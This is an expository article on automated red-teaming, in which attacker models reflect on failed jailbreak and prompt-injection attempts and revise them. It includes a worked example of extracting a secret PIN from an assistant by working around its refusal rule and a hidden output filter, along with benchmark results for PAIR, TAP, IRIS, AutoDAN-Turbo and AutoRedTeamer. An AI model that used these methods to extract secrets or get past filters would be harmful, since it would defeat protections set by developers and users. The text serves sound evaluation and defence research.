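# Automated red-teaming with LLM agents that reflect on failed attacks and revise them

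## How an attacker model learns from a failed attempt

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It dates back to the 1960s, when the United States military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines AI red-teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour. The systems tested here are large language models (LLMs), which produce text in reply to text, and agents, which are LLMs that can also use tools, read files or web pages, and act on a user's behalf.

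People can red-team by hand, but in automated red-teaming a second language model does much of the work. It writes an attack, reads the record of the failed attempt, explains why it failed, and tries again. The *target* is the model or agent under attack, together with any defence around it. The *attacker* is the model that writes and revises the attacks, and the *judge* is the program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A successful attack gives developers something to fix, but a long run of failures is harder to interpret because it can result from either a strong defence or a weak attacker.

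A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions against those of its developer or user. The software blogger Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean "jailbreak". Injection is possible because an LLM receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST compares this flaw to the one behind decades-old attacks on databases. An injection is *indirect* when the attacker hides the text in content that an agent reads, such as a web page, and in that case the user may be innocent. The two categories overlap, but in a survey of attacks on agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy, and not if it merely diverts the agent to another permitted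 task.

### From hand-written to model-written attacks

Early testers wrote their attacks by hand, which was expensive and left some attacks untested. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many types of abuse but overlooked this one.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, cited Tay as a reason to have a model write the test questions. In their method, an attacker model generated questions, the target (a chatbot with 280 billion parameters) answered them, and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) estimated how likely each answer was to be offensive. Given a plain request for questions to ask someone, the attacker produced half a million distinct ones, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive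 reply. The hand-written collection the researchers used for comparison held 2,598 questions.

They then tried to raise the hit rate. One variant added successful questions to the attacker's prompt as examples, another trained the attacker further on such questions, and a third used reinforcement learning, which shifts the attacker's weights towards whatever earns a high score. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible". This is *mode collapse*, the tendency to reuse one working technique in new wording, and it means that a high hit rate can come from a single weakness.

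Human testers were also still useful. Of the hand-written questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the plain request. Perez and colleagues took this as a sign that questions written by people and by models target different failures.

The 2022 method learned little from failed questions. Two of its three variants learned only from successful ones. In the third, a failure contributed only a low reward, because the classifier returned a number. The system did not record why the target had given a harmless answer.

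### The loop

Later attackers put a written diagnosis between one attempt and the next. PAIR, which refines jailbreaks over repeated attempts, is a well-known case. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, reduce the structure that most such methods share to a few steps. With k as the number of the attempt, counted from zero, they run as follows:

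1. The attacker submits an attack xₖ, and the target's behaviour leaves a record tₖ.
2. The judge reads tₖ and returns yₖ, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A success ends the loop.
3. On failure, a *critic* reads tₖ and writes a criticism cₖ.
4. A *proposer* writes the next attack, xₖ₊₁, from xₖ and cₖ.

The loop repeats until an attack succeeds or the attacker uses up its *attempt budget*, the number of times it may query the target for one goal. In the full algorithm, the proposer also receives the history of earlier attempts, and the researchers reset the target's environment each time so that every attack starts from the same state.

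For a chatbot, tₖ may be only a reply. For an agent, it also includes the agent's tool calls, their results, and the state in which the agent left its environment. This extra information matters because failures that look alike can have different causes. An agent that ends by doing something harmless may have prioritized another instruction, run into a safety rule, or used a tool that did not work, and each of these calls for a different next attack.

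One model can act as both critic and proposer. Kang and colleagues ask their critic to identify where the attempt failed, which instruction, constraint or observation was responsible, and what another attempt would need to change. They then hold the proposer fixed and count criticism as better if it leads to more successful attacks. This standard is sensible because language models easily write plausible explanations of a failure, and these can be wrong.

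The four steps require only *black-box* access, meaning that the attacker sees the target's inputs and outputs but not its internals. An attacker with *white-box* access also has the target's weights and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. It can therefore search for an attack numerically, without explaining in words why an earlier attempt failed.

### Three attempts on a secret PIN

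Suppose a company gives its chat assistant a four-digit PIN and an instruction never to reveal it. NIST calls an attempt to obtain such hidden text *prompt extraction*. In this example, the judge is a short program that looks for the four digits in whatever reaches the user. The company has also installed a filter, unknown to the attacker, that withholds any reply containing those digits.

The first attack, x₀, is a direct request for the PIN. The assistant declines and mentions its instruction. According to the critic, the assistant easily matched the request to the rule because the request named the PIN. The next attack should therefore appear to be about something else.

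The second attack therefore starts from a related topic. The assistant answers but leaves out the PIN. The new diagnosis is that the topic no longer triggers a refusal, and that the rule takes effect only when the assistant is about to state the PIN. The proposer then changes the task to give the assistant a reason to use the PIN other than reporting it.

The third attack gets an empty reply, which gives the critic very little to analyze. Since both earlier replies contained text, the empty one suggests that a separate component blocked an answer the assistant had already written. If so, the proposer should change the form of the answer. If the critic instead treated the empty reply as another refusal, the proposer would go back to changing the topic.

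The judge scored all three attempts 0. Those scores alone would show the attacker only that the attacks had failed, whereas the written criticisms contain three different findings about the target, the last of them uncertain. The judge can also mislead the attacker. It checks only for digits, so it would record another failure if a fourth attack obtained the number spelled out in words.

### Where the method came from, and where it keeps its lessons

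*Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) classifies the feedback a model can learn from by source (the model itself or something outside it) and by type (a score or language). An attack loop combines a score from the judge with language from the critic. This pattern comes from two general methods from 2023 that were not designed for attacks.

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model draft an answer, criticise the draft and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Performance rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks. The researchers asked for criticism that was specific (pointing to the phrase at fault) and actionable (naming a change to make). This helped more on some tasks than on others. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a text, it scored 43.2 with specific, actionable criticism, 31.2 with generic remarks and 0 with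 none. When it had to speed up computer code, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

Self-criticism hardly improved results in mathematics. GPT-4's score went from 92.9% to 93.1%, because the criticism rarely identified errors. On the same problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. Gains exceeded 5% when an outside source could flag the wrong answers. In an attack loop, the judge does this by flagging the failed attempt, so the critic only has to work out why it failed.

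In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an actor attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model turns the bare pass or fail into a short written lesson. The lesson goes into a small memory, usually of one to three entries, which the actor reads before it tries again. On household tasks in a text simulation, the agent completed 130 of 134 and beat strong baselines by 22 percentage points in 12 rounds of learning.

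A smaller test is more relevant to the attack loop. On questions that required reasoning over several documents, Shinn and colleagues compared an agent that saw the record of its last attempt (tₖ) with one that also wrote a reflection on it (cₖ). The reflection added 8 percentage points. However, those questions all had answers, while an attack goal may have no successful attack within reach. A critic that must explain the failure will produce an explanation anyway.

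The borrowed term *self-reflection* means a model's written account of why its last attempt failed, which is fed into its next attempt. In *Reflexion*, the model explains its own decisions, but an attack fails because of what happens inside the target, which the attacker can only infer. Kang and colleagues therefore also test having the target diagnose the failed attack. They call this self-criticism, where "self" refers to the target.

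An attacker model can keep lessons from failed attempts in the current conversation, in a stored memory, or in its weights. The conversation is the simplest place. *Self-Refine* appends every draft and criticism to the prompt, and the lessons last as long as the prompt does. A stored memory can outlive the conversation. AutoDAN-Turbo, one of the attackers in the survey by Mia and colleagues, discovers strategies over repeated interactions and retrieves them for later use. Work in 2022 used reinforcement learning to store lessons in the attacker's weights, where they persist without taking up room in the prompt. This requires a training run, however, and a tester cannot read what the attacker has learned about the target from its weights, as they could from a written memory.

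### Counting successes

The usual measure of an attacker is its *attack success rate* (ASR), which here means the share of test goals on which at least one attack succeeds within the attempt budget. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) gives the more typical meaning, the share of individual attempts that succeed. The two rates can differ widely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists them separately for an automated attacker called Shade, and calls the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked the "break rate". In areas such as cyberattacks and indirect prompt injection, single attempts seldom succeeded, but a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios.

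The same ASR can mean different things about a defence, depending on how the tester obtained it. A *static test* is a fixed list of attacks written without knowledge of the particular defence. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence. The PIN assistant might pass all hundred direct requests in a static test, but the test would leave the filter's weakness unexamined, because only an attacker that had run into the filter would have a reason to work around it. The title of *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of adaptive attacks on published defences, refers to the fact that the defender has to settle on a design first. An attack loop is adaptive by design, though it may adapt badly with a poor critic or a small budget.

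Allowing more attempts raises the measured success rate even when the attacker learns nothing. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is 1%, this is about 18% for 20 attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calculates that it is 98% for 392 attempts, and likens comparing the best of 392 attempts with a single attempt to comparing two-year survival in treated patients with three-year survival in untreated ones.

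Testers call this kind of repetition *best-of-N*. The attacker makes N independent attempts without learning between them, and only the best one counts. This is the natural control for an attacker that reflects. If a reflecting attacker succeeds on its twentieth query, it may have succeeded because it diagnosed its nineteen earlier failures or simply because it had twenty tries. Only a comparison with best-of-20 on the same goals can distinguish these explanations.

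## Renze and Guven's controlled experiment on self-reflection

A comparison with best-of-N can show that reflection helps an attacker, but not which part of a written reflection helps. Renze and Guven tried to measure the parts separately, using exam questions instead of attacks. They gave nine language models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions and let each model retry the ones it had missed, with a different kind of help each time. The models dated from late 2022 to April 2024 and ranged from Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

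The researchers drew 100 questions at random from each of ten existing sets. The sets covered science, medicine, mathematics, logic, common sense, English and three sections of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

### What each agent received

In the first round, a Baseline agent answered every question once, writing out its reasoning before choosing an option. Renze and Guven set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero.

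When a model answered a question incorrectly, it was given the question, its own reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote a reflection in five parts: an explanation of the mistake, keywords for the type of error, a worked solution, instructions for solving this question, and advice for similar ones. The researchers gave each part to a separate "agent" (the same model with a different addition to its prompt), which tried the question again. The sample prompt for the second attempt includes the reflection but not the model's earlier reasoning.

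Before the second attempt, a program redacted the letters and wording of the answer options from the reflections. It often removed harmless text too, but Renze and Guven preferred this to the risk of leaving an answer in. Only the Unredacted agent kept the full text, so its score measures how well a model does when its reflection contains the correct answer.

GPT-4 got 786 questions right in the first round and missed 214. Its results were as follows:

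| Agent | What it received | Accuracy | Missed questions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing (first attempt only) | 78.6% | – |
| Retry | Notice that its answer was wrong | 82.7% | 41 (19%) |
| Keywords | Labels for the type of error | 83.2% | 46 (21%) |
| Advice | General advice for similar questions | 84.0% | 54 (25%) |
| Instructions | Ordered steps for this question | 84.9% | 63 (29%) |
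| Explanation | An account of why the answer was wrong | 87.6% | 90 (42%) |
| Solution | A worked solution with the answer blacked out | 92.5% | 139 (65%) |
| Composite | All of the above | 93.2% | 146 (68%) |
| Unredacted | All of the above with nothing blacked out | 97.1% | 185 (86%) |

The accuracies look fairly close together because every agent kept the Baseline's 786 correct answers. The last column covers only the questions the agents retried, where the differences are large.

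### Differences between models and subjects

Renze and Guven report a similar pattern for all nine models, but their figures show Gemini 1.5 Pro to be an exception. It rose from 75.1% to 81.3% with Retry, and scored 81.2% with Explanation, 80.4% with Instructions and 81.5% with Composite, so the written reflections helped almost no more than telling it that it had been wrong. With the answer visible, it reached 97.2%. Claude 3 Opus benefited much more from the text, recovering 57 of its 208 missed questions with Retry and 116 with Explanation. Llama 2 7B recovered only 198 of its 703 missed questions even with the correct answer in its reflection.

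Results also varied by subject. GPT-4 missed 67 of the 100 questions in the LSAT's analytical reasoning section, almost a third of its total errors. Retry recovered 12 of these and Solution recovered 43. In the mathematics section of the SAT, a college admission test, GPT-4 missed only ten questions, of which Retry recovered nine and Solution eight. In medicine it missed 23, of which Retry recovered two and Explanation 15. One likely reason is that a model can fix an arithmetic slip by calculating again but cannot work out a medical fact it doesn't know, which an explanation written with knowledge of the correct answer can supply.

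### What the gains measure

The results are hard to treat as a benefit of reflection, mainly because each model wrote its reflection after seeing the correct answer, and blacking out the answer does not remove the reasoning that leads to it. In one example from the study, the model must multiply the number of letters in a city's name by the number in its state's name. Redacting the solution would hide the result, 16, but would still show that each name has four letters.

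Renze and Guven acknowledge in a footnote that the Explanation, Instructions and Solution agents leak information in this indirect way. They add that the models generated this information themselves, given only the correct answer. This is true, but a model without the correct answer could not have generated it.

The scoring also meant that an agent's score could rise but never fall. Agents retried only the questions that the Baseline had missed, and the researchers added any correct answers to the Baseline's 786. A gain over the Baseline therefore means little by itself, because random guessing would have produced one too. Guessing blindly among four options would recover about 54 of the 214 missed questions, more than the 41 that Retry recovered. This comparison is rough, because some of the question sets offer five options and the missed questions were the harder ones.

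The significance tests do not solve this problem. The researchers used McNemar's test, which compares b, the number of questions that changed from wrong to right, with c, the number that changed from right to wrong:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The design fixes c at zero. With the slightly corrected formula that reproduces the published values, (b − 1)²/b, an agent needed to recover only 13 of the 214 questions to reach p < 0.001, and every agent easily did.

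Retry is a fairer comparison than the Baseline for judging the content of a reflection. The Baseline had one attempt, while Retry, like the other reflecting agents, had a second attempt and was told that the first had failed. It differed from them only in having no reflection text. Explanation's gain is 90 questions over the Baseline but 49 over Retry, and Keywords' gain is 46 over the Baseline but five over Retry. Renze and Guven did not test whether these smaller differences could be due to chance. They were also unsure why Retry helped, and suggested that the model either took more care or chose its second most likely answer.

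In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) ran a similar experiment with stricter checks for leaked answers. They showed small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) their wrong answer and the correct one, and asked them to write a hint for themselves. If a hint revealed the answer, the model had to write another, and after three failures the researchers masked the answer. Accuracy rose by only 4.4% on average, whereas Llama 2 7B had gained 16 percentage points from its explanations in the 2024 experiment. The models and questions differ, so leakage may not account for the whole gap. Many of the small models' hints were also too general or inconsistent, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains.

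### Self-correction without outside feedback

Researchers disagree about whether models can correct themselves when nobody tells them that they are wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, call this *intrinsic* self-correction and show how much using an answer key can inflate the results. When they used the key to stop GPT-3.5 from revising answers that were already correct, its accuracy on a set of common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to change an answer, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of self-correction and was 41.8% after two.

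GPT-4 kept more of its first answers, but its accuracy on school mathematics still fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. The models could not reliably tell their right answers from their wrong ones, so they changed some right answers to wrong ones, a loss that one-way scoring cannot measure.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) traced the weakness to difficulty finding mistakes. Models struggled to locate an error in a chain of reasoning but performed better once they were told where it was. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models had trouble locating errors even when they could consult a reference solution.

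Agents may need to know why they failed as well as where. In *BenchTrace* (2026), agents that noticed a failure, located it and diagnosed its cause avoided repeating it more often than agents that found the right step but got the cause wrong. An attacker's critic may likewise correctly identify the moment a target refused but misunderstand why.

Newer models can sometimes improve their answers without outside feedback. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models and counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The largest gains came on logic puzzles in which a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on these puzzles rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and DeepSeek V3.1's rose from 78.6% to 92.7%. At most 2.1% of the puzzle answers changed from right to wrong, compared with up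 to 13.25% on sets of difficult reasoning and expert knowledge questions, where the gains were also smaller and less consistent.

These results fit with the older ones if checking is what limits self-correction. There is other evidence that models can correct themselves. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models, and the models often corrected them as they continued writing. But such corrections seem to be rare in ordinary use. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined models trained to reason at length and found that most of their reflections confirmed the answer they already had. Usually, less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one.

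Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with drawing more answers using the same amount of compute. Mirzaei (2026) made that comparison in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, using mathematics questions and models of up to 7 billion parameters. None of the methods tested reliably beat taking the most common of several independent answers. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried scored 3.6 to 10.1 percentage points lower than that baseline. The original Reflexion lets the model decide whether to try again, and the smallest model never reflected because it judged all its answers correct.

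An attacker needs only one success and a judge to recognize it, so it has no use for the most common answer. Programming tasks with automatic tests are closer to this situation. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small models up to eight further attempts at programs that had failed. In one condition, the model started afresh each time. In the second, it saw the failed program and a notice that it was wrong. In the third, it also saw the test results, and in the fourth, it wrote a diagnosis before trying again. For the smallest model, showing the test results seemed to add 12.2 percentage points over a single attempt, but the model scored 6.1 points lower than when it started afresh the same number of times.

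Seeing the failed program seems to have caused the harm. Models that saw it produced a nearly identical program in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% for those that started afresh. Writing a diagnosis reduced this copying but did not eliminate it. At 7 billion parameters, retries with a diagnosis did about as well as fresh attempts (82.8% against 82.0%) but generated two and a half times as much text. The harm shrank as the models' first attempts improved, so it may not apply to the much larger models that testers use as attackers. The result is still a reason for concern about attack loops, because they usually show the proposer its earlier failures.

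Good external feedback does help larger models. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed 70% of the problems in flawed responses by itself and 89% with a user's comments. A small model went from 26% to 53%. But models often fail to use feedback fully. *Feedback Friction* (2025) describes models that kept giving wrong answers after receiving targeted feedback from a model with access to the correct answers. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 also made limited use of a teacher's comments over several turns.

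### Matching the reflection types to a critic's reports

An attack loop falls somewhere between these two kinds of experiment. Its judge takes the place of the answer key, but only to the extent of reporting that an attempt failed. Nobody tells the critic what would have worked, and possibly nothing would have. The eight types of reflection therefore correspond to reports that differ in how much the attacker can really know:

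| Reflection type | Corresponding report in an attack loop | Can the attacker have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The judge's verdict of failure | Yes |
| Keywords | A label for the failure, such as a refusal, a filter or a broken tool | As an inference from the record |
| Advice | General lessons for other goals or targets | As an inference, usually from many attempts |
| Explanation | A diagnosis of what stopped the attack | As an inference that may be wrong |
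| Instructions | An ordered plan for the next attempt | As an untested proposal |
| Solution | A worked account of an attack that succeeds | No, unless it comes from earlier successes |
| Composite | The critic's full report | Only without the solution |
| Unredacted | The successful attack itself | No |

Retry is the only one of the eight agents that used no more information than a judge provides. Its 19% recovery rate with GPT-4 is therefore the only figure in the experiment with a direct counterpart in an attack loop, and even that rate comes from questions with only a handful of possible answers. The 42% for Explanation and 68% for Composite depended on the answer key, so they are not estimates of how much a critic's diagnosis would help an attacker.

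The attacker is better off than the exam results suggest in two respects. One-way scoring suits an attack loop, because the first success ends the search and a later failure cannot undo it. The critic also has a record of the target's behavior, such as the empty reply in the PIN example. The attacker is therefore not limited to intrinsic self-correction, and the poor results for that setting may understate what it can do.

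No red-teaming study appears to have tested Renze and Guven's eight types of self-reflection as feedback for an attacker. Their experiment is related to automated attacks by analogy and because both draw on the same earlier research. Kang and colleagues cite both Reflexion and Self-Refine, and *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), which describes an autonomous attacker, cites Reflexion.

Some attackers use similar reflections under other names. In *RedAgent* (2024), the judge gives a score and an analysis of the target's intentions, confidence and security mechanisms, much like a reflection of the Explanation type. The system also summarizes successful strategies in a memory, which resembles the Advice type. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a system that writes separate four-part reflections on failed and successful attacks, and analyzes the successful ones for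 features such as tone and fit with the agent's task. A successful attack is the closest thing an attacker has to an answer key, but Renze and Guven's agents never reflected on their successes.

The closest test of those of the eight reflection types that can work without an answer key comes from outside red-teaming. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer, without copying any from published tests. Three of the eight also graded the questions. When a question failed, the model that wrote it reflected on the failure and tried again with keywords, instructions, an explanation or no guidance. As with an attack, many outputs could succeed, and the models had no correct answer to consult.

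On average, the share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Keywords and instructions did no better than a plain retry. Explanations did slightly better overall, but the difference was not statistically significant in six of the eight models. Failed retries had the same type of fault as before in 85% of cases, compared with about 75% expected from how common each fault was. The graders agreed only moderately with human reviewers, so the exact rates are uncertain. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that much of the improvement came from having another chance. Some models restated the rule against copying in their reflections and then copied again. An attacker that did this would use up its attempts on variants of an attack that the target had already resisted, while its critic's reports continued to sound reasonable.

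## Benchmark trials of attackers that revise their prompts

Researchers usually test an attacker on a benchmark, a fixed list of harmful requests that the target should refuse. Each request is one goal, and the attacker looks for a wording that gets the target to comply. Six systems tested this way between 2023 and 2025 differ most in what information they keep. PAIR, TAP and IRIS start afresh with every goal, while AutoDAN-Turbo and AutoRedTeamer use lessons from earlier goals on later ones. The sixth system is only a reasoning model with a page of instructions.

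### PAIR: rewriting one prompt

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which uses the basic attack loop with a single model as both critic and proposer. After each failure, the attacker receives the prompt, the reply and the score, assesses what to improve (PAIR's form of self-reflection) and writes a new prompt. The target receives each new prompt without the history of the attack, which the attacker sees in full.

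PAIR can run many of these conversations in parallel. Chao and colleagues settled on 30 conversations of at most three prompts each, or up to 90 queries per goal. Their main test used the 100 goals of JailbreakBench, with the open model Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker. The judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier they chose because it rarely labeled harmless replies as jailbreaks, although it missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human annotators had identified.

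PAIR succeeded on 88% of the goals against the small open model Vicuna 13B, 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4 Turbo, but only 4% against Llama 2 7B and none against Claude 2.1. On average, a successful attack on Vicuna took ten queries and 34 seconds and cost about three cents.

Further tests suggest that revision contributed less than the name implies. When Chao and colleagues let conversations run to 12 prompts, most successes came on the first or second, and an attacker writes its first prompt before it has any failure to learn from. In conversations of more than 50 prompts, performance dropped because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. Running thirty short conversations, with only two revisions in each, is close to best-of-N.

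The researchers also removed parts of the attacker's instructions. Without the written assessment, PAIR's success rate against Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%. That difference of six goals in 100 could easily be chance, because the complete version scored 88% with the same attacker and target in the main test. Without the examples of attacks, the rate fell to 76%. The instructions came in three versions, based on role-playing, logical argument and appeals to authority, and the role-playing version achieved 82 of the 88 successes against Vicuna in the main test.

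### TAP: branching and pruning

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR into TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). Where PAIR revises a failed prompt once, TAP revises it several ways and keeps the most promising results. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker writes four variations of every prompt it has kept, with the history of earlier attempts in view.
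2. An evaluator model discards variations that no longer ask for what the goal asks for.
3. TAP sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search.
4. If nothing scores 10, TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts and starts another round, up to a limit of ten.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a *beam search*, which keeps only a fixed number of the best candidates at each depth. A full round can produce 40 prompts, so a search is allowed hundreds of attempts, but most successful searches end long before reaching that limit.

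The tests used 50 goals from AdvBench, with Vicuna 13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of goals and PAIR on 60%, and TAP used fewer queries on average (28.8 against 39.6). Against GPT-4o, the rates were 94% for TAP and 78% for PAIR. Both methods did worse against Claude 3 Opus, where TAP reached 60% and PAIR 24%, but TAP needed twice as many queries as PAIR. Attacks on Llama 2 7B again almost always failed, with success rates of 4% for TAP and zero for PAIR.

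Mehrotra and colleagues then removed pruning and branching separately, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full method scored 84% with 22.5 queries per goal. Without pruning, which discards off-topic prompts, it scored 72% and needed 55.4 queries. Without branching, it wrote only one variation at a time and scored 48% with 33.1 queries, even though the researchers ran this version 40 times per goal and counted a success in any run. TAP's biggest measured gain therefore came from writing several revisions and selecting among them, since the single-variation attacker also read its failures and reasoned about how to improve.

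The two studies also show how the design of a test can affect a defence's score. When Chao and colleagues tested SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, it lowered PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 48% to 25%. However, they had PAIR find its prompts against the undefended model and then replayed them against the defended one, so PAIR could not revise them in response to the defence. Mehrotra and colleagues instead ran their attackers directly against targets whose replies passed through a Llama Guard filter. On GPT-4, the filter lowered PAIR's rate from 60% to 39% but TAP's only from 90% to 84%, so testing with PAIR alone would have made the filter look much more effective.

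### IRIS: a model that attacks itself

Ramesh, Dou and Xu (2024), in *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation*, used the same model as attacker and target. Their method, IRIS, sends the request and treats any reply of fewer than 20 words as a refusal. After a refusal, IRIS has the model explain why the attempt failed and revise the prompt, for up to four rounds. Once the model gives a longer answer, IRIS has it rate that answer for harmfulness and rewrite it to score higher. The process takes at most 13 queries.

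IRIS succeeded on 98% of the same 50 AdvBench goals against GPT-4 and 92% against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by a human, with an average of fewer than seven queries. The researchers compared these results with PAIR and TAP figures from the TAP study, which had tested an older version of GPT-4 Turbo.

Self-explanation accounts for only part of this success, despite the paper's title. Two runs of the full method reached success rates of 100% on GPT-4 and 98% on GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 68% and 54% without the final rewriting step. Ramesh and colleagues also tried the final step on harmless answers that had not come from refined prompts. This worked for 80% of the goals with GPT-4 Turbo, 50% with GPT-4 and 14% with an earlier release of GPT-4 Turbo. Much of the success on the newer release may therefore come from its vulnerability to requests to rewrite text rather than from the attacker learning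 from refusals.

The explanation may also help by keeping the attacker cooperative, even if the diagnosis is wrong. According to Ramesh and colleagues, a well-trained model tends to refuse when simply asked to improve a failed attack, and asking for an explanation first prevents this. Their tests do not separate this effect from the benefit of the explanation's content. The IRIS tests also cannot establish whether the target is better at explaining its refusals or at writing the next attack. Kang and colleagues later examined this question by giving the critic and proposer roles to different models.

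More capable models were generally better at attacking themselves. IRIS succeeded on 18% of goals with Llama 3 8B and 94% with Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger model being better at following the procedure. The Claude 3 models resisted the refinement step, but when the researchers applied the final step to prompts that GPT-4 Turbo had refined, they succeeded on 80% of goals with Claude 3 Opus.

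### AutoDAN-Turbo: a library of strategies

An attacker that retains nothing between goals may have to rediscover the same technique many times. To avoid this, AutoDAN-Turbo (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) stores the strategies it learns in a library. It counts any text that made one attempt score higher than another as a strategy. A summarizer model compares a weaker attempt with a stronger one and records the difference with a name, a definition and an example. The system therefore never has to explain a failure in isolation.

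The system files each strategy in the library under the target's reply to the weaker attempt. When the target replies to a new attack in a similar way, the system looks up what helped after such replies. In the PIN example, after an empty reply, it would look up whatever had worked after earlier empty replies. If a strategy once raised the score by more than 5 points, the system tells the attacker to use it. If the best available strategies gained between 2 and 5 points, the attacker may combine them. If they gained less than 2, the system gives them to the attacker as approaches to avoid.

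Liu and colleagues started the library with 50 goals, then made five passes through the 400 goals of a larger benchmark, HarmBench, with up to 150 rounds per goal. They froze the library before attacking the same 400 goals again. For the final scores, they used HarmBench's own judge, a version of Llama 2 13B trained for the purpose.

AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate averaged 57.7% over eight targets. The next best attacker, Rainbow Teaming, which uses eight strategies written by people, averaged 33.1%. The difference is 24.6 percentage points, a relative improvement of 74.3%. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 88.5% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo but only 1.6% of the time against Claude 2.1. Some of the test requests had also been used to build its strategy library, which could have inflated these results, but probably not by much, because the success rate fell by less than 4% on requests from other collections.

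A transfer test suggests where the gains come from. Liu and colleagues gave seven different attackers a library of 21 strategies learned in attacks on Llama 2 7B. Against Llama 3 8B, the success rate ranged from 39.2% with Llama 2 7B as the attacker to 57.0% with Llama 3 70B. Letting the attackers continue learning added at most 4.9 points, so the choice of attacker mattered more than further learning in this test. A larger attacker was not always much better, however. In the main trial, the small model Gemma 7B averaged 56.4%, almost as much as Llama 3 70B.

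### AutoRedTeamer: a record of which attacks worked

AutoRedTeamer records how well each attack method has performed. One agent searches recent research for jailbreak methods, writes code for the promising ones, and adds to the toolbox those that succeed on at least 30% of a small trial set. For each goal, a second agent chooses a method, carries out the attack, checks the judge's verdict, and applies another method if the first one fails.

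The second agent chooses an attack using three records: similar past goals and the attacks used on them, each attack's success rate and cost, and what the agent has already tried on the current goal. It also writes a reason for each choice that links the attack to a supposed weakness in the current case.

*AutoRedTeamer* compares it with older attackers on 240 HarmBench goals, using GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives success rates, with the average number of model calls per goal in brackets. This count includes calls to the attacker and other helper models, so it is higher than the number of queries to the target.

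| Attacker | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60% (26) | 53% (27) | 81% (25) | 4% (25) |
| TAP | 60% (762) | 66% (683) | 88% (632) | 5% (723) |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% (8) | 76% (6) | 96% (3) | 2% (258) |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% (14) | 69% (16) | 96% (9) | 28% (12) |
| One expert-written jailbreak | 63% | 37% | 91% | 14% |

The paper's main claims, a 20% higher success rate on Llama 3.1 70B and a 46% lower cost, seem to rest on different comparisons. AutoRedTeamer's 82% success rate is 15 percentage points (22% in relative terms) above AutoDAN-Turbo's and 22 points above PAIR's and TAP's. The 46% saving matches the drop from PAIR's 26 calls to AutoRedTeamer's 14, but AutoDAN-Turbo needed only eight. AutoDAN-Turbo also did better than AutoRedTeamer on GPT-4o.

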